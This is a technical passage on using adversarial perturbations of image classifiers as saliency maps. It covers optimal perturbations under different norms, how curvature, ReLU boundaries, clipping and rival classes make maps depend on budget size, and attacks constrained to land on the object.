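An attacker limited to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε wants to make w·δ as negative as possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ cannot be lower than −‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, and it reaches this value only if δ points in the opposite direction to w. The best perturbation is therefore δ = −εw/‖w‖₂, whose direction does not depend on ε.

The same inequality proves the minimum-norm formula that DeepFool uses. To bring the margin to zero, the attacker needs w·δ = −M(x), which requires a length of at least M(x)/‖w‖₂. Only one perturbation is that short:

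δ = −M(x)w / ‖w‖₂².

The minimal perturbation's length is the distance to the decision boundary, and its shape is the gradient of the margin. For the three-pixel image the distance is 0.42/4.58 = 0.092, which is why the attack with ε = 0.1 succeeded and the one with ε = 0.01 did not. A normalised heatmap keeps only the shape. Normalising also removes the effect of the factor of 1.02 by which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied DeepFool's final perturbation to push the image just past the boundary.

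With several classes, the attacker has to find the nearest boundary. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* gives the distance to it as the smallest value, over all other classes, of the score difference divided by the length of its gradient. This boundary need not belong to the class with the second-highest score, because a lower-scoring class can be closer if a small change to the image raises its score sharply.

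For a more general view, consider the condition that Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, derived for the best ℓ2 perturbation of a curved loss:

δ = ε∇L(x + δ) / ‖∇L(x + δ)‖₂.

The best perturbation points along the gradient at the attacked image, whereas FGM uses the gradient at the original image. If both gradients have the same direction, FGM satisfies this condition. The condition was derived for a loss that is convex within the budget, which ensures that the best perturbation uses the whole budget.

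Even when every class score is linear, the heatmap can depend on the size of the perturbation if there are three or more classes. With two classes it stays the same, because the usual loss depends only on the margin and rises whenever the margin falls. With more classes, the gradient of the loss is a weighted mixture of the gradients for the competing classes, and the weights change as the image changes. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.97, class B 0.02 and class C 0.01. Brightening pixel 1 raises B's score relative to the correct class at a rate of 10, and brightening pixel 2 does the same for C. The loss gradients for pixels 1 and 2 are then in the ratio 2 : 1. The best perturbation changes the two pixels in the ratio 2.1 : 1 at ε = 0.01 but 4.2 : 1 at ε = 0.1, because concentrating on B raises the loss more when the perturbation is larger.

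In *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) proved that including the curvature of the loss hardly changes the perturbation's direction if the network is almost certain of its prediction and has many classes. The proof makes the strong assumption that all other classes have the same tiny probability. Still, on 1,000 ImageNet images, the maps with and without curvature were nearly the same when confidence was high and differed substantially when it was low.

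Real linear regions are also small. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* notes that they typically end before the decision boundary. In its ImageNet experiments, the linear formula still gave a realistic estimate of the distance to the boundary, even though iterative attacks consistently found shorter perturbations than a search along the gradient of the loss.

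### Penalties instead of a budget

Some attacks have no explicit budget and penalise large changes instead. Elliott and colleagues started from an attack of this kind before adding their own constraint. It chooses δ to minimise

(M(x + δ) − T)² + λ‖δ‖₂²,

where T is a negative target for the margin and λ sets the cost of changing the image. If the margin is linear, the derivative with respect to δ is zero when

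(M(x) + w·δ − T)w + λδ = 0.

So δ must be a multiple of w. Writing δ = −kw and solving for k gives k = (M(x) − T)/(λ + ‖w‖₂²), and therefore

δ = −(M(x) − T)w / (λ + ‖w‖₂²).

The target T and the penalty λ affect only the factor that multiplies w. With the values Elliott and colleagues used in their localisation tests, T = −2 and λ = 1, the three-pixel image has k = 2.42/22 = 0.11 and δ = (0.44, −0.22, 0.11). Raising λ to 100 gives δ = (0.08, −0.04, 0.02), which is exactly the minimum-norm perturbation. With any larger λ, the attack stops before the boundary and the prediction does not change. All of these settings produce the same normalised heatmap, so tuning T and λ cannot improve it while the margin stays linear.

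Singla and colleagues' saliency maps show the absolute value of the perturbation that maximises the loss minus a penalty on the perturbation's size. With a linear approximation of the loss, where g is the gradient, and a squared ℓ2 penalty of weight λ₂, that perturbation is g/(2λ₂), so λ₂ changes only its scale. They noted that the scale does not affect the display because they normalised the maps by clipping at the 99th percentile.

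Singla and colleagues also used an ℓ1 penalty to make the map sparse, and this penalty does change the heatmap. In the linear case, an ℓ1 penalty of weight λ₁ moves each gradient value toward zero by λ₁, stopping at zero. With λ₁ = 1.5, the gradient (4, −2, 1) becomes (2.5, −0.5, 0) before scaling, so the heatmap is (1, −0.2, 0) instead of (1, −0.5, 0.25). λ₂ still affects only the scale, while λ₁ affects which pixels appear.

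### How the norm changes the map

ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ belong to the family of ℓp norms, which raise the absolute changes to the power p, add them up and take the p-th root. Roth and colleagues give the best perturbation of a linear function for the whole family. For p between 1 and infinity, the change to pixel i is proportional to

sign(gᵢ)|gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)).

The budget only multiplies this expression, so the direction is fixed for every choice of p. The exponent acts like a contrast control on the gradient map:

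| Norm | Exponent | Absolute map for g = (4, −2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | limit as the exponent grows | (1, 0, 0) |
| ℓ1.5 | 2 | (1, 0.25, 0.06) |
| ℓ2 | 1 | (1, 0.5, 0.25) |
| ℓ3 | 0.5 | (1, 0.71, 0.5) |
| ℓ32 | 0.03 | (1, 0.98, 0.96) |
| ℓ∞ | 0 | (1, 1, 1) |

Only the ℓ2 norm reproduces the gradient map. The ℓ1.5 map is the same as the squared ℓ2 map, so a viewer cannot tell whether the contrast comes from the attack or from how the map is displayed. For a greyscale image, all norms strictly between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ rank the pixels in the same order, so their maps receive the same deletion and insertion scores.

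Like FGSM's perturbation, the minimum-norm ℓ∞ perturbation has the same magnitude at every pixel. For the three-pixel image it is (0.06, −0.06, 0.06). Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper used this uniformity in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024). They used FGSM to change each value by one brightness level, then undid the changes in the order given by another method's saliency map and measured how quickly the original class probability returned.

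An ℓ∞ map can still show which values have a gradient of exactly zero. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) specifies that the sign of zero is zero, so the attack doesn't change those values. In a colour image, another pattern appears if the software adds the signed channel changes before taking the absolute value. A pixel gets 3ε if all three channels change in the same direction, and ε if one changes in the opposite direction to the other two. This pattern shows whether the signs agree, not how much the pixel matters. If the signs were random, a quarter of the pixels would be three times as bright as the rest.

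Mehouachi and Jabari measured the difference between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations by the angle θ between them:

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (‖g‖₂√d),

where d is the number of input values. For the three-pixel gradient, the angle is 28°. If all gradient entries have the same size, it is 0° and ℓ∞ loses nothing. If only a few of many entries are large, it approaches 90°. ℓ∞ therefore discards the most information when the gradient singles out a few pixels, which is when a heatmap would be easiest to read.

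An ℓ1 budget has the opposite effect, because all of it goes to one input value, which in a colour image is a single channel of a single pixel. If several values tie for the largest gradient, any split of the budget among them is equally good, and the formula by Roth and colleagues divides it evenly.

### What the attack adds to the gradient

If the ℓ2 map is exactly the same for every budget down to zero, it must equal the gradient map, because the direction of the best ℓ2 perturbation approaches that of the gradient at the original image as the budget approaches zero. The attack then adds no information to the gradient, and forty steps of it would produce the same picture as a single gradient computation. Other norms change only the contrast, which can also be changed without an attack.

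The gradient here is that of the loss or the margin, which can differ from the class-score gradient that Simonyan and colleagues displayed. If a pixel raises the scores of a dog class and a wolf class equally, it can be bright in the class-score map for "dog", but it is zero in the map of the margin between the two classes. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* describes the margin gradient as showing what separates an image from its nearest competing class.

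The equivalence also works in reverse, so a saliency map can be used as an attack. In *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020) derived the smallest perturbation as a multiple of the difference between the gradients of the competing and predicted classes. To avoid searching for the competing class, they used only the gradient of the correct class. Moving each pixel against the sign of this gradient lowered the accuracy of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including networks trained to resist attacks. This is only partial evidence for the equivalence, because the attack used only the signs of the saliency map.

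Elliott and colleagues described ℓ2 perturbations as a "slightly robustified" estimate of the gradient, because an attack can take some of the network's nonlinearity into account. It can do so only if the perturbation leaves the linear region, and then the map may depend on the perturbation's size.

A size-invariant attack map also has the gradient's weaknesses. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) points out that the gradient of a linear classifier is w for every image, and argues that it therefore cannot count as saliency. The logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on handwritten 3s and 7s is such a classifier. Its FGM map is the same for every 3 and has the opposite signs for every 7. Without the signs, every digit gets the same heatmap, and so does a blank image. Deep networks have this problem to a lesser degree. Sarpong and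 Commey explain that the gradient of a ReLU network's output is constant within each linear region. Two images in the same region therefore have identical margin maps, even if a pixel is dark in one and bright in the other.

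## When does the size of the perturbation change the heatmap?

The heatmap changes with perturbation size if the attack pushes the image in a different direction at different sizes, or if clipping or rounding distorts the perturbation. The direction can change because the loss is curved, because the image crosses into another linear region, or because a different class becomes the easiest to reach. Multi-step attacks can also give different maps because of their random starts and step sizes, even on a linear network.

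### Curvature

Take an image with two pixels, and suppose that changing them by a and b raises the loss by

2a + b + 2b².

At the original image the gradient is (2, 1), so pixel 1 matters twice as much as pixel 2. The slope for pixel 2 is 1 + 4b, however, so it gets steeper as the attack brightens that pixel. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget maximises the expression subject to a² + b² = ε². The best perturbation is parallel to the gradient at the attacked image, which gives

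b / a = (1 + 4b) / 2.

Solving this together with the budget gives the following maps:

| Budget ε | Best perturbation | Its normalised map | One-step map |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | close to 0 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| 0.1 | (0.086, 0.052) | (1, 0.60) | (1, 0.5) |
| 0.354 | (0.25, 0.25) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
| 1 | (0.39, 0.92) | (0.43, 1) | (1, 0.5) |

The ranking reverses at ε = 0.354, but the one-step map is the same at every ε. Using the one-step perturbation barely weakens the attack at ε = 0.1, where the loss rises by 0.2276 instead of 0.2282. At ε = 1, the loss rises by 2.64 instead of 3.40. A one-step map that doesn't change with ε is therefore not evidence that the network is linear.

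Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, derived how quickly the gradient turns. For a small step of size α in direction v, the cosine between the gradients before and after the step is about

1 − (α²/2)‖h⊥‖², with h = Hv / ‖g‖.

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and h⊥ is the part of h perpendicular to the gradient g. In the two-pixel example, a step of length 0.1 along the gradient gives a cosine of 0.997, which is a turn of about 4°. Doubling the step quadruples the difference between the cosine and 1. Curvature that only lengthens or shortens the gradient has no effect on the map.

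### Crossing into another linear region

The class scores of a ReLU network bend only at the boundaries between linear regions, so the best direction can jump there. Suppose the loss rises by

2a + b + 3 max(0, b − 0.05).

The last term is a ReLU unit that switches on when pixel 2 has brightened by 0.05, which raises that pixel's slope from 1 to 4. The best perturbation that leaves the unit off gains 2.236ε, and the best one that switches it on gains 4.472ε − 0.15. These gains are equal at ε = 0.067. The best map is exactly (1, 0.5) below that budget and (0.5, 1) above it.

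An attack that takes small steps from the original image doesn't find the second map until the budget reaches 0.112, because it keeps moving along (2, 1) until pixel 2 has changed by 0.05. For budgets between 0.067 and 0.112, it still returns the first map, although a more damaging perturbation exists.

Large networks have many such boundaries, and each crossing usually changes the gradient only a little, so the map tends to change gradually. Roth and colleagues found that training a network on attacked images enlarges the linear regions around real images but not those around random points in the input space.

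### Pixel limits and rounding

Clipping can change the ranking of the pixels even if the network is linear. Suppose the first pixel of the three-pixel image has the value 0.98, the maximum is 1, and the other two pixels are far enough from their limits to avoid clipping. At ε = 0.1, the FGM perturbation is (0.087, −0.044, 0.022) before clipping, but pixel 1 can rise by only 0.02. The clipped perturbation is (0.02, −0.044, 0.022), and its map is (0.46, −1, 0.5). Pixel 2 is now the brightest and pixel 1 the darkest, although pixel 1 still has the steepest gradient. At ε = 0.01, pixel 1 rises by only 0.009, so clipping changes nothing and the map is (1, −0.5, 0.25).

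A multi-step attack can use the leftover perturbation budget on the other pixels. The best perturbation within the limit at ε = 0.1 is (0.02, −0.088, 0.044), so pixel 1 falls to 0.23 of the brightest value in the heatmap.

If a pixel starts exactly at its limit, the map is wrong there in the same way at every perturbation size, so comparing maps made with different sizes cannot reveal the error.

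Clipping also shortens the perturbation, in the example from a length of 0.1 to 0.053. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) therefore reports the size of its perturbations after clipping as well as the nominal budgets. Nieradzik and colleagues point out that clipping does not reduce the strength of an FGSM attack, because the ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change. That is true as long as at least one value can move by the full ε, but many other values may have moved less.

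Rounding to 8-bit values, which already distorted the three-pixel map at ε = 0.01, distorts it more at smaller ε. At ε = 0.004 only pixel 1 still changes, by one level, and at ε = 0.002 no pixel changes. FGSM avoids this problem if ε is a whole number of levels, such as 1/255, which is one reason Nieradzik and colleagues preferred it to the ℓ2 version.

### A different rival class

An attack on the margin reduces the predicted class's lead over its strongest rival, and which rival is strongest can depend on the budget. Suppose all scores are linear. Class B is 0.2 behind the predicted class, and changing pixel 1 closes that gap at a rate of 1. Class C is 0.5 behind, and changing pixel 2 closes its gap at a rate of 5. With a budget of ε, the attacker can reduce the margin to 0.2 − ε by using pixel 1 or to 0.5 − 5ε by using pixel 2. Pixel 1 is the better choice up to ε = 0.075 and pixel 2 after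 that, so the map switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1) even though the scores are linear.

In this example the attack reaches class C at a distance of 0.1 and class B at 0.2. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, estimated such distances from the gradients at the original image and used them to choose target classes on ImageNet. For two images that had withstood AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, the successful targets were the 18th and 52nd highest-scoring classes. A viewer would probably not guess which class such an attack map contrasts with the prediction, so the caption should name it.

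Cross-entropy, the −log p loss that most attacks use, produces a more gradual version of this effect. Its gradient is

∇L = Σ p_k (∇S_k − ∇S_y), summed over all classes k other than the correct class y.

The weights p_k are the class probabilities, which shift during the attack. This is why the map in the previous section's three-class example depended on the perturbation budget even though every class score was linear.

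### Random starts and step sizes

A common variant of FGSM first changes every pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε, then takes one sign step, usually of size 1.25ε, and clips the total change in each value to the same range. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) proved that the random start shortens the perturbation on average. At ε = 8/255, the variant's perturbation has about the same ℓ2 length as an ordinary FGSM perturbation at ε = 7/255.

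The random start also leaves a pattern in the heatmap. If the loss is linear, 37.5% of the values start too far on the wrong side of zero to reach the full ε. They end between 0.25ε and ε, and their brightness depends only on the random number. Two runs with different random numbers have a cosine similarity of about 0.94 because all the signs agree, but the rank correlation between their absolute values is about zero, so the brightness patterns of the two heatmaps are unrelated. Someone who draws new random numbers for each perturbation size could easily mistake this difference for an effect of size.

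On a linear loss, taking more steps removes the random pattern because every value can reach its limit. On a real network, a value does not reach its limit if the sign of its gradient keeps flipping, and its final value depends on the step size. For example, if PGD starts at the original image and takes steps of ε/4, every value ends at a multiple of ε/4 unless a pixel limit interferes. Each colour channel of the heatmap then has at most five brightness levels.

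A fixed step size can also create false agreement between maps for different ε. Ten steps of 1/255 change each pixel value by at most 10/255. An attack that starts at the original image never reaches a limit of 16/255 or 32/255, so the maps for these two values of ε are identical for any network.

### How far real networks are linear

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how linear the loss is by gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the ℓ∞ budget. It is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget, and close to 0 if the two gradients are nearly at right angles.

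Much of the evidence comes from adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. Using a one-step attack such as FGSM saves time, but the training can suddenly fail. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network loses its resistance to the multi-step attack PGD but still resists FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed it in a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. Within one pass through the training data, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, and the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations showed the same drop. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

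They traced the mechanism in a much smaller network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, so small changes to the image switched many ReLU units on or off. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the failure.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the failure more closely, also on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Within 100 training batches, the cosine between the one-step and ten-step directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. If every value moves by the full ε, the share of matching signs fell from 91% to 50%, the level expected by chance. Accuracy on unattacked images rose from 73% to 80% over the same batches. Good accuracy on unattacked images therefore doesn't guarantee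 that a one-step map resembles the map from a stronger attack.

Teymourian and colleagues examined a failed network at many perturbation sizes. It had been trained against FGSM at 8/255, and its accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. An FGSM perturbation has the same direction at both sizes, so the heatmap would not show this difference.

The budget at which one-step training fails depends on the data and the training method:

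| Training | Works | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM on CIFAR-10 | up to 6/255 | from 7/255 |
| FGSM with a random start on CIFAR-10 | up to 9/255 | at 10/255 |
| FGSM on ImageNet | at 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255 | no failure observed |
| FGSM fine-tuning of a pretrained network | below 16/255 | at 16/255 |

The first three rows come from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, and the last from *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025). On ImageNet, adding a random start made the result worse, and the alignment collapsed at 6/255 after three passes through the data. These budgets apply to networks shaped by one-step training, so they are not safe limits for attack maps in general.

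Networks are more linear after successful adversarial training than after ordinary training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compared the two on 10,000 ImageNet images at 4/255 and found that the linearity error was about a hundred times smaller for the robust networks. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measured the largest gap between the true loss and its linear approximation within the perturbation budget, and found that the loss becomes more linear if training uses more PGD steps. Both measures are absolute errors, so a network with a flatter loss scores better even if its gradient turns just as much. The heatmap depends only on how much the gradient turns, which the cosine between gradients measures directly.

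Roth and colleagues came closer to measuring how the map itself changes with perturbation size. For each image, they found the single input direction that changes the network's output most under the linear approximation. They then compared this fixed direction with ℓ2 perturbations of increasing size on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. For every training method, larger perturbations aligned less with this direction. The alignment was closer for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones.

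Random directions make the gradient look more stable than it is along adversarial ones. Melamed and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed, relative to its original length, in robust networks at 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The change stayed very small along random directions. Along the gradient, each hundredth of the path changed it very little, but the changes added up to a larger total. A relative change of r can turn the gradient by at most arcsin r, so a total of 0.5 would allow up to 30°. Andriushchenko and Flammarion likewise found much larger linearisation errors along FGSM perturbations than along random ones of the same size. They also found that the error depends on the ℓ2 length of the perturbation even if the largest change to any pixel value stays at 8/255.

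*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) measures the cosine between the gradients at successive PGD steps. For an ordinary network, the cosine was moderate at first and then fell. It stayed high for a network trained at ε = 0.1 and rose gradually for one trained at ε = 0.2. Small turns accumulate here too, so the gradient can turn a long way overall even when the cosine between neighbouring steps is high. For example, ten 5° turns in the same direction add up to 50°, although each has a cosine of 0.996.

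### Checking a map at several budgets

None of these measurements can tell a practitioner whether a particular map depends on its budget. Running the attack at several budgets can:

1. Choose about five budgets, each twice the last, from one that leaves the prediction unchanged to one that clearly changes it. Keep the number of steps and the random seed the same, and scale the step size and the random start with ε.
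2. Save the signed perturbations after clipping but before rounding. Record how many values the pixel limits cut short, and which rival class scores highest on the attacked image.
3. For each pair of budgets, compute the cosine similarity of the signed perturbations and the Spearman rank correlation of the absolute changes per pixel.
4. Repeat one budget with several random seeds and compute the same two numbers, to learn how much the maps differ by chance.
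5. Only then normalise the maps and look at them.

The examples above show why it helps to have both numbers:

| Example | Budgets compared | Cosine | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved loss | near 0 and 0.1 | 0.997 | 1 |
| Curved loss | near 0 and 1 | 0.76 | −1 |
| ReLU boundary, best perturbation | below and above 0.067 | 0.80 | −1 |
| Pixel limit | 0.01 and 0.1 | 0.78 | −0.5 |

In three of these cases the brightest pixel changed, despite a cosine near 0.8. The rank correlation reflects the reversal, but not the second pixel's rise from 0.5 to 0.60 in the first row. On a full-size image, a few large changes dominate the cosine, while thousands of faint pixels, whose order may be mostly noise, dominate the rank correlation. Pixels that stay at zero at every budget inflate the rank correlation, as they did in the dispute over the randomisation test, so it is better to leave them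 out. For FGSM the rank correlation is useless because nearly all the absolute changes are tied.

There is no general threshold for a good cosine. For an image with 150,528 values, two unrelated perturbations have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance, but the perturbations are still 73° apart. The variation between random seeds is a more useful standard. If perturbations made with two budgets differ no more than those made with two seeds at the same budget, the check has found no effect of size. If the perturbations vary greatly between seeds, the map is unreliable at any budget. When the map is blurred for display, the comparison is worth repeating on the blurred versions, because blurring may cancel scattered differences.

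If the heatmaps agree across budgets, the attack found nearly the same direction at every size tested. With an ℓ2 attack whose smallest budget is tiny, that direction should also match the gradient. The heatmaps may also agree because the attack is weak, for example if it stops before reaching a ReLU boundary. Agreement does not show that the map is a good explanation. For a one-step attack, comparing budgets can detect only the effects of clipping and rounding.

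If maps made with different budgets differ more than maps made with different seeds, the records from step 2 can help explain why. A rising number of clipped values points to pixel limits as the cause, and a new rival class suggests that the attack is now moving the image toward a different class. If neither has changed, the likely cause is curvature or region boundaries. The small-budget map then shows which pixels matter for slight changes to the image, and the large-budget map shows which pixels do the most damage when changed together. Both maps can be correct, so the caption should state the budget and the norm.

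Five budgets with forty steps each take 200 gradient computations, which removes much of the advantage of a low-compute attack. A quicker screening computes the gradient at the original image and again after a one-step ℓ2 attack, then takes the cosine between the two. Teymourian and colleagues use a similar comparison to predict catastrophic overfitting. A low cosine shows that the one-step direction is no longer the best one at that size. A high cosine at a single size is weaker evidence that it still is, because the gradient can turn away and back between the two points, so the screening should also cover several sizes.

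## Why do perturbations scatter across the image, and what makes them land on the object?

Attacks spread over the whole image instead of staying on the object partly because images have so many pixels that tiny changes add up, and partly because deep networks greatly amplify some small changes. Researchers have made perturbations land on the object either by constraining the attack or by training the network differently.

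### Many small changes and a few amplified ones

As Goodfellow and colleagues showed for linear models, an attack can raise the loss a great deal by changing every pixel slightly. Much of the change can fall on the background because it has so many pixels. Suppose the object covers 20% of an image, and the gradient is twice as large at each object pixel as at each background pixel. The best ℓ2 perturbation is proportional to the gradient, so it changes each object pixel twice as much. But there are four times as many background pixels, so two thirds of the total absolute change falls on the background. Changing only the object would require a perturbation with a 41% larger ℓ2 norm to get the same effect.

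High dimension does not explain why some attacks succeed by changing only a few pixels, or even one. Elliott and colleagues offer a second explanation: deep networks have exploding gradients. Each layer of a network can enlarge a change to its input in certain directions. If every layer enlarges a change by a factor of 1.5, sixteen layers enlarge it about 657 times. During training, engineers control this problem by normalising activations or capping the gradient. An attack searches for the directions that the layers amplify, and these need not involve the object, so the perturbation can be a faint pattern in the sky.

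Elliott and colleagues built an attack that cannot use the amplified directions. If scatter came only from the number of pixels, this attack's perturbations should have scattered just as much. Instead, they gathered on the object, though they stayed invisible to the eye. Elliott and colleagues concluded that both explanations are partly right, because amplification accounts for much of the scatter, while the large number of pixels still lets an imperceptible change alter the prediction.

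### Penalising changes inside the network

Their attack adds one term to the penalised attack described earlier. It chooses δ to minimise

(M(x + δ) − T)² + λ′ Σ ‖C_l(x + δ) − C_l(x)‖₂² + λ‖δ‖₂².

The first and last terms, with the margin M and its negative target T, are the same as before. In the middle term, C_l(x) is the list of activations in layer l, and the sum runs over a chosen set of layers. This term, called a perceptual loss, penalises changes to the activations in the network's intermediate layers. Minimising the whole expression amounts to searching among images whose activations stay within some distance of the original's. This set of images is the "perceptual ball" in the paper's title.

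A linear approximation shows how the new term changes the map. Let w be the gradient of the margin, and let A be the matrix that converts pixel changes into changes in the chosen activations. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

δ = −k (λI + λ′AᵀA)⁻¹ w,

where I is the identity matrix and k is a positive number. The target T affects only k, so it still has no influence on the normalised map while the margin is linear. The penalty weight λ′ does, because it changes the direction of δ.

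For example, suppose that an object pixel and a background pixel affect the margin equally, but the background pixel disturbs the activations three times as much, and the two disturbances are perpendicular. Without the penalty, the absolute map is (1, 1). With λ = λ′ = 1 it is (1, 0.2), and with λ′ = 10,000 it is (1, 0.11). With the penalty, the map ranks pixels by their effect on the margin relative to how much they disturb the activations. The formula doesn't include where objects are, so whether the perturbation lands on them has to be tested by experiment.

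Elliott and colleagues ran most tests on VGG19, a 19-layer ImageNet classifier, with λ′ = 10,000, λ = 1 and T = −2. For the pointing game, which used a different classifier and larger images with several objects, they chose λ′ = 1,000 and T = −10. They again made the maps from the squared changes, with or without a blur. The table compares the penalised attack with Grad-CAM and with the same attack without the penalty.

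| Test | Ordinary attack | With the penalty | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error at the best threshold (lower is better) | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Deletion, attack maps unblurred (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Insertion, attack maps unblurred (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.6% |

The penalty improved the attack map on every test. The penalised map's deletion score of 0.07 was the best of all the methods compared, but its insertion score was far behind Grad-CAM's. Blurring it with σ = 5 raised the insertion score to 0.63 but worsened the deletion score to 0.12, so no version of the map did well on both. In the pointing game, always choosing the centre of the image already scores 69.6%, which leaves a method at most 30.4 points to gain. On a harder subset with small objects and a distracting second class,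 the penalty raised the score from 62.9% to 69.0%, compared with 74.0% for Grad-CAM.

Another baseline, which uses only the image and not the network, did better than the ordinary attack map. Elliott and colleagues subtracted a blurred copy of each image from the original and used the size of the difference as a saliency map. This baseline scored 0.14 on deletion and 0.59 on insertion. The ordinary attack map with a blur of σ = 2.5 was worse on both, at 0.15 and 0.54. The penalised map with the same blur outperformed the baseline on both, at 0.11 and 0.62.

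The penalised attack benefited from using different layers for different tests. Localisation used ReLU layers 4 to 9, deletion and insertion used layers 0 to 12, and the pointing game used only layer 9. The blur also varied, from none for the best deletion score to σ = 48 pixels for the pointing game. For localisation, the researchers chose the layers using the first 1,000 images and then tested on the first 2,000, so half of the test images had influenced the choice.

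Their results for other layers show roughly how much this matters. On the 1,000 tuning images, the localisation error at a fixed threshold ranged from 0.425 for the best set of layers to 0.574 for the last layer alone. The ordinary attack had an error of 0.50 with the same kind of threshold on the full 2,000 images, so a bad choice of layers can be worse than no penalty. Deletion scores were less sensitive to the choice of layers. Every set scored 0.10 or lower on 500 images, and most scored 0.08 or lower, so tuning is unlikely to account for the whole gain on that test.

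In the example pictures, the penalised perturbation highlights a butterfly among flowers and the texture inside a pair of socks, where many other methods highlight edges. It also highlights a person's legs behind a lawnmower. Elliott and colleagues count this as a localisation error, but a classifier trained on photographs of people mowing lawns may use the legs. In that case, a map confined to the lawnmower would score better but explain the classifier less well. The maps depend on what the network has learned, since they faded almost completely as the researchers randomised its layers.

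### Attacking through a generative model

Another way to constrain an attack is to allow only changes that produce a realistic image. Elliott and colleagues considered this but thought generative models could not yet handle photographs as varied as ImageNet's. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) applied it to handwritten digits and faces, which are easier to model.

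Their attack changes the image's latent code, a short list of numbers from which a generative model can rebuild the picture. If z is the code, G the generator and f the classifier's score for the desired class, each step is

z ← z + η∇f(G(z)),

where the gradient is with respect to z and η is the step size. The attack repeats this until the score reaches a target, so it has no perturbation budget. For the face classifiers, the target was a probability of 0.75 for an attribute the classifier had not found, or 0.25 for one it had.

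The generator filters the gradient. Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, and let B be the matrix that converts small changes in the code into changes in the pixels. A small gradient step of size η in the code changes the image by about ηBBᵀg, whereas a step of an ordinary attack changes it by ηg. Multiplying by BBᵀ removes any part of g that the generator cannot reproduce, such as isolated specks. The digit model's code had 64 numbers for 784 pixels, so the model could reproduce only a small share of the possible pixel patterns.

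The resulting edits are easy to see. When the digit classifier misclassified a 6 as a 0, the attack lengthened the stroke at the top left until the classifier labelled the image a 6. For faces, Goldwasser and Hooker also trained simple models to predict labelled attributes, such as lipstick or white hair, from the latent code. They reported how much each prediction changed between the original and altered face. These scores explain the decision by named attributes instead of pixels, which is useful for changes, such as lighting, that affect the whole image.

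The generator also introduces errors. Some rebuilt faces differed from the photograph in profile, eyes or hair before the attack began. A heatmap should therefore show the difference between the altered image and the rebuilt original, because comparing the altered image with the photograph would make the reconstruction errors look like part of the explanation. In one attack on a gender classifier, the altered face had much shorter hair, but the attribute scores did not reflect this because the dataset has no label for hair length. An edit may also include features only because they occur together in the generator's training images. Goldwasser and Hooker aimed for ease of use and did not compare their method with a wide range of others, so their results show that the edits are realistic but not how accurately they identify what the classifier uses.

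### Large perturbations of a robust network

The other approach keeps the attack the same and trains the network to be harder to fool. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, combined this with deliberately large perturbations. They trained networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images, with a penalty on the squared derivatives of the class scores with respect to the pixels. They used the altered image itself as the explanation, shown in full colour next to a picture of its difference from the original.

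To produce an explanation, their algorithm raises the probability of a chosen class by following its gradient. Whenever the perturbation exceeds a set size ρ, the algorithm shrinks it, then continues following the gradient. The size is the root-mean-square change, which is the ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. Turning a black image white is a change of size 1.

They first considered stopping at the decision boundary, as a minimum-norm attack does, but found that the boundary was sometimes too close to the image for recognisable features to appear. They instead set ρ by hand to make the difference visible, using 0.075, 0.1 or 0.15 in different figures, and gave no rule for choosing among these values. They described a change of 0.01 on CIFAR-10's small photographs as virtually imperceptible. A ρ of 0.1 corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of 5.5 on those photographs and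 38.8 on a 224 by 224 colour image.

At these sizes, the explanation changes with the size of the perturbation. Woods and colleagues varied ρ from 0 to 0.2 and saw new features appear as it increased. In one photograph, shading on the left side of a face gradually turned into a cat. If the network were linear over this range, a larger ρ would only have strengthened the same pattern.

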